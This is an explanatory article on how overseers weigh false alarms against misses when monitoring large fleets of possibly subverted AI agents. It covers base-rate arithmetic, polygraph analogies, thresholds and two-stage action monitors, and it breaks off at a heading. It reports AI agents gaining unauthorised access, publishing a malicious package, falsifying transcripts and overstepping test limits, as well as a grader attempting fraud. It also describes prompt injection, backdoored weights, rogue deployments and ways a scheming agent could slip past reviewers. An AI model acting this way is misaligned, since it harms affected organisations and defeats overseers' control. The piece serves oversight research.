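# The costs of suspicion when overseeing many AI agents, some of which may be subverted

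## What a subverted agent is and what suspicion costs

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and call other software, often for hours without a person watching. Companies and governments now run such agents in large numbers, and some of those agents may come to work against the people they should serve. Every search for these subverted agents raises false alarms, uses up reviewers' time and delays good work, and some searches identify the wrong suspect.

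Suppose a software company runs a thousand agents, all copies of one model, to fix bugs and answer customers' tickets. A monitoring program flags agent 612 because, while repairing a billing script, it opened a file of passwords and copied part of it into an unrelated folder. The repair may have needed a password, which the agent then put in the wrong place. A customer's ticket might have contained a hidden instruction to collect passwords, or an employee might have asked for them. The model might also have a fault, in which case the other 999 agents have it too. Reading the log takes an hour, stopping the agent delays the repair, and stopping all thousand shuts down customer support. Ignoring the flag does no harm if the agent only misplaced a password it needed.

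A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs. A monitor is a person, program or model that reads what agents do and flags what looks suspicious. A flag can apply to a single action, a session (one run of an agent on a task, usually with many actions) or the agent as a whole. A thousand agents is not a large fleet by current standards. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments in July 2026.

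### What counts as subversion

A subverted agent is an agent that works against the people it should serve, whatever the cause. The definition leaves out intent because when an agent is first flagged, the overseer has to act without knowing its intent. Martin and Mercer (2025) take a similar view in *I'm Sorry Dave*, which draws on personnel security, the protection of organisations from their own staff. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and add that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They treat intent as a matter of degree. A language model's apparently calculated deceit may be a by-product of an ambiguous prompt or of patterns in its training data.

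In practice, the border between subverted agents and other agents is blurred. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant in Australia that altered a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. In a sense, it was serving its user at the expense of the gym and the other customer. Nobody had subverted it, but a monitor at the gym would still have had good reason to flag it.

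### How agents become subverted

The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom set out most of the known causes in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026).

Some faults come from training, which rewards a model for results that its developers can measure. The model may learn to reach those results in ways the developers would not have approved. The agencies give the example of an agent that is assigned to keep a system running and switches off security updates because they require restarts. Such faults can be hard to trace. In September 2026 the developer Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. It found two recurring faults: the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet,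 and they were willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. A search through several generations of models and training data found no single root cause.

Tampering, by contrast, requires an enemy. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds to any input. Someone who can alter the weights, or slip material into the training data, can build in bad behaviour before an organisation installs the model. Martin and Mercer compare this with infiltration by a spy, and cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behaviour on a certain date. Later safety training did not remove all of the deception.

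An outsider can also subvert an agent by planting instructions in text it reads, an attack called prompt injection. It works because language models do not reliably separate their instructions from other text, so they may follow a command in a web page or email. The agencies describe a phishing email whose text gets a mail-reading agent to download malware.

Operators can misuse an agent more directly. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it does. An investigation confined to the agent would miss the employee, who is the hostile party.

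Finally, compromise spreads from an agent to others that trust its output. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes compromise passing between separate assistants merely through files their users share. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of interacting agents and found that shared memory, newly created agents and inherited permissions can preserve a compromise after its original source is gone. Researchers have studied recovery from compromise much less than its spread.

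How far suspicion should extend depends on the cause of the subversion. A training flaw or altered weights put every copy of the model in doubt. A planted instruction casts doubt on the agents that read the same text, and a malicious operator casts doubt on the agents that person can command. The flag on agent 612 doesn't show the cause or whether the agent has passed anything on. If it has, the overseer must also check whatever it has written to.

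### Right and wrong flags

Suppose now that two of the thousand agents really are subverted, and that the monitor flags eleven agents, one of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subverted (2) | 1 correct flag | 1 miss |
| Harmless (998) | 10 false positives | 988 correctly left alone |

A false positive is a flag on something harmless. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful case that goes unflagged. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, which in this fleet is 2 in 1,000. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags (10 of 998, about 1%), and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it fails to flag (one of two). Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 1 in 11. A given flag therefore has a 91% chance of being wrong, which is easily confused with the 1% false-positive rate. The monitor's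 threshold is the level of suspicion at which it raises a flag, and lowering it generally means fewer misses and more false positives.

Real overseers do not know the base rates in the top row of the table, and the available estimates vary enormously with the setting. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the full records of agents' runs, and found four incidents of serious unauthorised access, spanning seven runs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory and found no confirmed case of sabotage. Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, one model overstepped the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.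 The model had internet access in that test, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. A base rate therefore describes a model in a particular situation, so a rate measured in office work is weak evidence about a hacking exercise.

Such counts also include only the incidents that someone found. Anthropic's first search, through roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that had internet access and contained one of the four incidents.

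### What both errors cost

The most visible burden of suspicion is review time. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to examine the July 2026 break-in, in which about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. They had some 1,300 very long transcripts, and METR acknowledges that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. That inquiry followed a real attack, but reading the logs thoroughly takes about as much time and money when the suspicion turns out to be unfounded.

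Suspicion also blocks and delays work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer, which is sensible but leaves those cases waiting for review. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats the trade-off between security, performance and coordination as fundamental for systems of interacting agents.

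A false accusation can ruin a person's career, as it did for loyal officers during the CIA's mole hunt of the 1960s. An AI agent has no career, so much of the harm from falsely accusing one falls on the people around it, such as the team that depends on its work or the employee whose instructions now look sinister. False accusations also discourage the cooperation that personnel security relies on, because colleagues and managers who have watched one have reason to keep their concerns to themselves.

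Suspicion can also distort judgement. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations underestimate covert insiders because they treat a lack of evidence as evidence that there are none. The warning is fair, but an investigator who applies it without limit can no longer clear anyone, since a skilled traitor would also have a spotless record. Investigating the wrong agent also gives the real culprit time. If agent 612 merely followed a line that someone had planted in a ticket, whoever planted it can write more tickets during a week spent examining the agent. Logs do not always prevent this mistake because, as Yang and colleagues point out, they can show where harm travelled without establishing which interaction caused it.

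Failing to catch a subverted agent can also do serious harm. In one of the incidents Anthropic examined, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An agent with access to payments or contracts could do comparable damage inside its own organisation. The worst case is a group of agents that escapes oversight altogether. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* calls this a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that AI companies' internal agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments at that time but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase.

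False alarms are easier to notice than misses. They happen daily, and although each does little harm, they annoy people who can complain. Misses are rare and may be discovered months later or never, but a single one may do more harm than years of false alarms. An overseer will end up flagging everything if they count only misses, or switching the monitor off if they count only complaints.

### Why mole hunts, and where the comparison fails

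Intelligence agencies have long faced a version of this problem with people. A mole is a member of an organisation who secretly works for its adversary, and a mole hunt is a search for a mole whose identity, and often existence, is unknown. An insider-threat program is a permanent system for spotting employees who may misuse their access. AI agents resemble insiders in the ways that matter most to a defender, since they have legitimate access and others rely on their work. The five countries' agencies describe a compromised agent as an insider threat. Martin and Mercer argue that decades of experience with human insiders can guide the oversight of AI, though they concede that the evidence for many personnel-security practices is limited. The human record is especially useful for studying the costs of suspicion because it covers whole organisations over many years, and fleets of AI agents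 have no such history yet.

Agents are easier to investigate than employees because they can be copied and restarted. Investigators routinely return an agent to an earlier point in its work and change one piece of evidence. Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript with edited evidence, and found that stronger hints that its target was real barely changed what it did, and that only unambiguous proof made it stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt a different incident as a simulation. The model often attacked in the simulation even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The weakness of this method is that a model may act differently when the stakes are real.

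Agents also leave far fuller records than employees do, including written reasoning. But these records are long, repetitive and not always reliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Written reasoning can also mislead monitors. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

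Agents work quickly, which makes them harder to oversee. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a weekly review would probably have come after the damage.

The largest difference is that copies of a model may share one fault. A human mole's colleagues are no more likely than anyone else to have been born disloyal, but when one copy of a model misbehaves because of its training, every copy is suspect, including those with clean records. In the UK test, 34 of the 43 runs stayed within bounds, but they were runs of the same model as the other nine. Agreement among copies is also weak evidence, since a shared model or prompt can lead them all to the same wrong answer. Examining each agent separately is not enough either. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that harmful coordination may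 look just like ordinary interaction even to an observer who sees every message.

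## Estimating how many alarms will be false

Before switching a monitor on, an overseer can estimate how many of its flags will be false. The estimate depends on the base rate b, the false-positive rate f, and the detection rate d, which is the share of harmful cases the monitor flags (one minus the miss rate).

Suppose the monitor looks at N cases. Then bN of them are harmful, and the monitor flags bdN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and it flags (1 − b)fN of them. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

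precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

For the earlier fleet with two subverted agents (b = 0.2%, d = 50%, f about 1%), the formula gives 1 in 11, the same as the count.

When harmful cases are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so the monitor raises roughly f / (bd) false flags for each correct one. Even a monitor that caught every harmful case would raise more false flags than correct ones unless its false-positive rate was below the base rate. Psychologists call failing to account for this the base-rate fallacy.

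### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, used it to screen employees for spying. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence and calculated the results at two thresholds for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. They assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

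| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| All who fail | 1,606 | 41 |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, about 200 loyal employees fail for every spy who fails. The strict threshold reduces that to about 20, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access. The strict threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

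The committee expected real polygraph screening to do worse than this, partly because spies might learn to control the responses that the polygraph measures. The committee's accuracy estimates also came from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes, where the examiner can ask about a known event. Screening questions have to be general, so even honest people may be unsure what counts as a yes. Monitors of AI agents face a similar problem. Whether an agent deleted a file without permission is a much narrower question than whether it is working against its operator, and a monitor that is accurate on the first question may be less accurate on the second.

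The National Research Council committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. A threshold that caught most spies would implicate hundreds or even thousands of innocent people for each spy. Screening might still deter spies and prompt confessions, but those benefits come from people's belief in the test. The committee found no evidence that a real polygraph draws more confessions than a fake one that the examinee believes is real. It was more concerned that security officials would also believe in the test and relax other precautions for employees who had passed.

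Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they only occasionally screen for very rare conditions. When they do, either the test is far more accurate than the polygraph or a better test is available to check positive results. The polygraph had no such follow-up test, so the committee advised agencies that insisted on using it to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for acting against the employee. Overseers of AI agents are better placed to check an alarm because they can rerun the flagged agent under altered conditions.

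The department's program appears to have shrunk afterwards, from covering more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. At a 16% false-positive rate, that would cut the false alarms in one round of testing from about 3,200 to 400 or fewer. Precision would improve only if the employees still tested were more likely to be spies than those no longer tested, which is plausible for people in the most sensitive posts.

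### One hostile action in 100,000

Suppose a company has a thousand agents that each take 100 reviewed actions a day, and one of those 100,000 daily actions is hostile. The monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a detection rate of 83%. It raises about 400 false alarms a day and flags the hostile action on five days out of six. That is about 480 false alarms for each correct one, or a precision of 0.2%. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, the false alarms take 33 hours of work a day.

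Both rates come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which tested a monitor on overeager actions, such as using a password the agent happened to find while honestly trying to finish its task. A subverted agent that hides its purpose could be much harder to detect. If the detection rate fell to 20%, there would still be 400 false alarms a day, because they all come from harmless actions, but there would be about 2,000 false alarms for each correct flag.

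The result depends far more on the base rate than on the detection rate. With the monitor unchanged, precision runs from nearly perfect to nearly nil:

| Base rate | Precision | False flags for each correct one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 95% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 68% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 48 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 480 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 4,800 |

The 8% in the top row is the base rate in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models can foresee unethical actions by AI models. It is an estimate of how many users' requests are malicious, which was the closest available stand-in for how often models misbehave. To count as informative, a monitor must catch at least 75% of unethical actions, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct. None of the models struck the balance needed for reliable use, even though a base rate as high as 8% makes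 the second standard easier to meet. A monitor that only just met both standards would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If one action in 100,000 were hostile, it would raise about 3,700 false flags for each correct one.

In real searches, false alarms can make up a larger share of all alarms than in any row of the table. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access marked 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Only seven runs belonged to the serious incidents, so at best one mark in 1.3 million was correct. That is too many transcripts for people to review, and Anthropic used its own models for much of the work.

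### Flags on actions, sessions and agents

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) measured how much the unit matters. In its experiment, an agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and another agent spent up to 20 rounds pressing for it. A detector scored each call to the model (one request that ends in a reply or a tool use), with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls.

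Episodes in which the agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If each call independently had a 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in 23 calls would be 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. Only 59% of these harmless episodes had a flag. Raghav attributes the gap to clustering, with several flags in some episodes and none in others. Variation in episode length may also explain part of it, since the 69% assumes that every episode had 23 calls.

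The relevant figure depends on what a flag triggers. If it sends one call to a reviewer, the reviewer reads about 5% of the harmless calls. If it halts the agent, more than half of the harmless episodes stop before they finish. Raghav also tried a stricter threshold that flagged only about one harmless episode in 20. It caught 26% of the episodes in which the agent leaked the secret, while the looser threshold had caught 82% of the leaking calls. Strict thresholds were also hard to set in advance. One chosen on the detector's own training episodes flagged 29% of harmless episodes in the test, instead of the intended 5%.

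At the looser threshold, 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. That is over a hundred times the precision in the fleet example, even though this detector had a much higher false-positive rate. The difference comes from the base rate, because the experiment was designed to produce leaks and 38 of the 1,825 scored calls (about 2%) leaked. If one call in 100,000 leaked, the same detector would raise about 6,700 false flags for each correct one.

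In everyday use, the rate per session also appears to be much higher than the rate per action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include an action that the monitor blocked. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, and Anthropic had modified the monitor since measuring the 0.4% rate. Still, a rate of 0.4% per action would put a false flag on 10% of sessions if each session had about 26 reviewed actions.

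Over longer periods, the share of agents with at least one false flag climbs towards 100%. If false flags were independent, the 400 in a single day at the company with a thousand agents would fall on about 330 different agents, and after a week 94% of the agents would have at least one. By then the overseer can learn little from whether an agent has ever been flagged, and has to consider how many flags it has and what they were for.

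When false alarms cluster, more agents keep clean records, but the rest attract more suspicion. An agent that handles passwords all day may be flagged repeatedly because of its job, and the same monitor is likely to repeat the error if it checks again. Similarly, the National Research Council wrote that truthful people may respond to a polygraph as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty.

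### When copies share a fault

The calculations so far have treated agents as independent, but copies of one model have the same weights. In a hypothetical mixed fleet of 1,000 agents, each agent has an independent 0.1% chance of being subverted, perhaps because each reads different text from outside. In a uniform fleet of the same size, there is a 0.1% chance that the shared weights are bad and all 1,000 agents are subverted. Otherwise, none are. Both fleets have a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

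| | Mixed fleet | Uniform fleet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that any one agent is subverted | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The same chance after one flag on it | 7% | 7% |
| The same chance if a second agent also has a flag | 7% | 86% |
| Flags to expect across the fleet | about 11 | about 10 if the weights are sound, about 800 if they are bad |

Taken alone, a flag on one agent implies the same chance of subversion in both fleets, because any one agent starts with the same 0.1% chance. In the mixed fleet, the other agents' flags add no information about that agent, so the overseer has to investigate about 11 flagged agents one at a time, and on average ten of them are harmless. In the uniform fleet, the total number of flags shows whether the shared weights are bad. The expected total is about 10 if they are good and 800 if they are bad, and random variation is only about 3 flags either way around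 the 10 and about 13 around the 800. A small sample is often enough. If one copy is flagged and the next five are not, the chance that the weights are bad falls from 7% to about 3 in 100,000.

These results assume that the monitor's mistakes on different copies are independent, which is doubtful. Copies of a model have the same habits, so a monitor that misreads a habit in one copy will misread it in the others. A new version of the model, or a change to the instructions that all the agents receive, could produce 800 flags overnight even if no agent is subverted. Suppose the chance of such a harmless surge is 1%, ten times the chance of bad weights. Then 800 flags mean only a 9% chance of subversion. The fleet has become a single case with a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so hundreds of flags are little more evidence of subversion than one. So many flags do show that the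 agents have something in common, which the overseer should look for before examining agents individually.

A low total can also be falsely reassuring, because the monitor may have the same blind spot for every copy and bad weights may not affect every run. If the copies in the uniform fleet misbehaved as often as the model in the UK AI Security Institute's test (9 runs in 43), there would be about 175 flags, which is clearly more than ten. But a hidden behaviour that appeared in 1% of runs would produce only about 18 flags in all, and a fleet with sound weights would reach that number by chance on roughly one day in 70.

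### Where a base rate can come from

The base rate is the least certain number in these calculations, because nobody can count undetected traitors. For human insiders, the fullest public count is *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a research office of the US Defense Department. It covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Of the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 37 held a security clearance when they started.

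Just over 4 million people held clearances at the end of the 2016 fiscal year (Federation of American Scientists, 2018). With 37 known spies, that is about one for every 108,000 cleared people. The polygraph committee's example assumed one spy per thousand, which is about a hundred times more favourable to the test. At one in 108,000, the sensitive threshold would fail about 22,000 loyal employees for each spy.

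That estimate is too low because it counts only discovered spies whose cases became public, and Herbig has no doubt that there are others. For example, Marta Velazquez, a lawyer for several US government agencies, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but the public didn't learn of it until 2013. If the authorities had found only a tenth of the spies, the true figure would be about 1 in 11,000. In other ways the estimate is too high. The 37 began spying at different times over 26 years, and a screening test can catch only those who are active when they take it. Many more than 4 million people must also have held clearances over that period.

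The numerator and denominator of the fraction also depend on definitions. PERSEREC counts some people who only attempted or intended espionage, and some who were never convicted. Passing secrets to a foreign government accounted for 95% of the offenders who began in the 1980s but 78% of those who began later, partly because the authorities increasingly treated offences such as leaks and export violations as espionage. For the denominator, ClearanceJobs (2021) reports that 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in the 2019 fiscal year, but only 2.9 million had active clearances. And 29 of the 67 recent offenders had no clearance when they began, so a program that watches only cleared staff would be watching the wrong population. Many people in that position relied on an accomplice who had a clearance.

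For AI agents, the obvious source is developers' incident records, where the choice of population matters even more. The four incidents in Anthropic's large search come to 1 in 120 million transcripts. The company's first scan found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000, but it covered only the 141,000 or so transcripts in which, Infosecurity Magazine reports, the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, though they describe largely the same events.

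Incident records also lag behind events, as they do in espionage. The break-in that Anthropic's first scan missed happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (SecurityWeek, *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). Anthropic did not find it until August. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A few months is a short delay for espionage but a long one for AI models, since a developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone can estimate how often it misbehaved.

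Calculating a rate from the 19 incidents would require the number of runs that produced them, and the count depends on how well OpenAI searched. In one case an agent got past the access controls of a government website, and the automated grader (a model that scores other models' work) did not consistently mark this as a problem. In another, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs and cut those runs off from the live internet. The wider monitoring could raise the number of recorded incidents and the loss of internet access could lower it, even if the models are no more or less trustworthy than before.

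An organisation that has found no hostile agents can still set an upper limit on the base rate of harmful cases. If it searches n cases with a method that would catch every harmful one, and finds none, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 100,000 sessions, that limit is about 1 in 33,000. If the method catches only half of harmful cases, the limit doubles to about 1 in 17,000. If the method cannot detect careful sabotage, the search sets no limit on how common such sabotage is.

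An organisation can also estimate the base rate from its own reviews. If 0.4% of actions are flagged and reviewers confirm one flag in 500, there are 8 confirmed hostile actions per million. Dividing by a detection rate of 83%, to allow for missed hostile actions, gives a base rate of about 1 in 100,000. This estimate has the advantage of describing the organisation's own agents and work, but it depends on reviewers recognising hostile actions and on a detection rate that may not hold for subverted agents.

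With sources this poor, an overseer should repeat the calculation with several base rates. A false-positive rate of 0.4% on 100,000 daily actions produces about 400 false alarms a day whether one action in a thousand is hostile or one in a million, so the overseer can plan the reviewers' workload without knowing the base rate. But how to treat a flagged agent does depend on the base rate, because the chance that the flag is correct is about 17% at one in a thousand and 0.02% at one in a million.

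## Setting the threshold and arranging the reviews

How suspicious an agent must look before the overseer acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that stopping an honest agent for a day wastes $1,000 of work, and that leaving a subverted one running does $1 million of damage that stopping it would have prevented. If p is the chance that a flagged agent is subverted, the overseer should stop it when

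p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000

Let F be the cost of acting on an honest agent and M the cost of leaving a subverted one alone. Rearranging gives the general rule:

p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of subversion. In this example the overseer should act once the odds pass 1 to 1,000, or a chance of about 0.1%. At exactly those odds, the overseer would stop 1,000 honest agents for each subverted one, and the two kinds of loss would be equal.

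### How strong the evidence must be

Before any monitoring result, the odds of subversion are b / (1 − b), where b is the base rate. Evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is to come from a subverted agent than from an honest one. The evidence is strong enough when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds against subversion are 9,999 to 1. If a miss is 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm, the evidence has to be about 10 times likelier from a subverted agent than from an honest one. Other base rates and costs give very different answers:

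| Base rate | Ratio needed if a miss costs 100 times a false alarm | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the monitor's detection rate divided by its false-positive rate. For a monitor with an 83% detection rate and a 0.4% false-positive rate, it is about 200. If 1 in 10,000 agents is subverted, and missing a subverted agent is 1,000 times as bad as stopping an honest one, such a flag easily justifies stopping the agent, even though about 98% of the agents stopped would be honest. If only one in a million is subverted, the flag is too weak to justify stopping the agent.

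The average flag can pass this test even when the weakest flags fail it, so an overseer choosing a threshold should look at the cases that a lower threshold would add. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and fails 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each extra spy. The move is worthwhile only if missing a spy does more than 260 times as much harm as failing a loyal employee. This calculation helps when nobody can put a figure on M, because it is often easier to say whether 260 is too high or too low.

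The harm a false alarm does also depends on who receives it. OpenAI accepts over-sensitive checks when it trains models to write code, since a program handles the results, but it prioritizes avoiding false alarms in code reviews that developers have to read.

### If a miss would be catastrophic

The rule seems to justify suspecting every agent once a miss is costly enough. If a subverted agent could do $100 million of damage, the required likelihood ratio at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 falls to 0.1, so the overseer should stop every agent that has no strong evidence in its favour. Passing the monitor isn't strong enough evidence, because with a detection rate of 83%, an honest agent is only about six times more likely to pass than a subverted one, and the overseer needs it to be ten times more likely. If subverted agents hide well and the monitor catches only 20% of them, passing is almost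 no evidence of honesty.

One reply is that reviewers have limited time. The rule weighs each false alarm separately, but when reviewers are fully occupied, every extra alarm takes attention from another. Suppose the company whose agents take 100,000 reviewed actions a day has enough staff to read 400 alarms. A sensitive monitor that flags 93% of hostile actions and 8.5% of harmless ones would produce about 8,500 alarms. Reviewers could read fewer than one in 20, and if they chose at random they would find about 4% of the hostile actions. With a less sensitive monitor that flags 83% of hostile actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, they could read nearly every alarm and find up to 83%. The less sensitive monitor would still catch more if each miss did more harm, but there would be a stronger case for hiring reviewers and for having them read the most suspicious alarms first.

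A large monitoring program can send very few sessions to staff for review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own coding agents' sessions over five months, and about 1,000 raised alerts that went to its safety and security staff. That is fewer than one in 10,000, and many of the 1,000 were deliberate tests.

Delay also does more harm when there are more suspects. Stopping a whole fleet shuts down customer support and is itself dangerous if some of the agents were installing security updates. F for the whole fleet can therefore be much more than a thousand times F for one agent.

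The overseer can start with a step that is cheaper than stopping the agent. If 1 in 10,000 agents is subverted and each subverted agent would cause a $1 million loss, the expected loss per agent is $100. Any step that reliably prevents that loss and costs less than $100 per agent is worth taking on every agent, even without evidence that any particular one is subverted. A step that works half the time is worth up to $50 per agent.

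Automated checks take far less time than human review. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a system that tries out an agent's command in an isolated copy of its environment and has a model judge the effects. The median wait was 3.2 seconds, and the checks cost about two cents per task. At that speed, an agent that takes 100 reviewed actions a day would wait about five minutes in total. A person who spent five minutes reviewing each action would need more than eight hours.

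Doctors use the same reasoning. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of a disease. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing, and between them the doctor should test. A cheap, safe and accurate test widens the middle range. If an overseer has a good automated check, the lower threshold may be so close to zero that the overseer checks every agent, but stopping an agent still requires real evidence.

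The objection still holds where a single action could do irreversible harm and no practical check would reliably catch it. But in that case it supports withholding the dangerous access from every agent more than it supports searching the fleet for subverted ones. Anthropic applies a rule of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. The automatic monitor is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, so a user who wants to do so has to change modes or run the command personally. This treats every agent as a suspect, but it rarely hinders honest work because few honest tasks need such an action.

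### Two-stage review in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running most commands, and users approved 93% of the requests. In March 2026, Anthropic described an alternative called auto mode, in which a monitor makes those decisions. Some actions skip the monitor, including file reads, which change nothing, and edits to project files, which the user can inspect and reverse. The monitor checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions before they run.

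The monitor works in two stages, both based only on the user's messages and the commands the agent is trying to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because planted instructions would usually arrive there. In the first stage, a model immediately decides whether to allow an action, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, the same model reconsiders it in the second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only the rest need the slower reasoning.

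Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

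The first stage misses few of the 52 overeager actions, but to do so it blocks about 850 of the 10,000 ordinary ones. The second stage releases about 810 of those ordinary actions, along with about five overeager ones that the first stage had blocked.

The cost-ratio rule can show whether that exchange is worthwhile. The second stage releases about 8% of all harmless actions and 10% of all overeager ones. An overeager action is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to be released as a harmless one, so a release is almost no evidence that an action is overeager. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the second stage avoids about 7,800 false alarms for each extra miss, so it is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm.

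The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee refused them or someone flagged them afterwards, so the set leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

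OpenAI's similar system relies more on limiting what agents can do without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may work freely. A reviewing model examined the other 720 and refused seven, and only three ended with a question to the user. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, which removes false alarms without making the reviewer more lenient.

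Neither company designed its system mainly to catch a model with hostile aims. Anthropic tuned auto mode to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could submit requests that look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

### Improving the evidence

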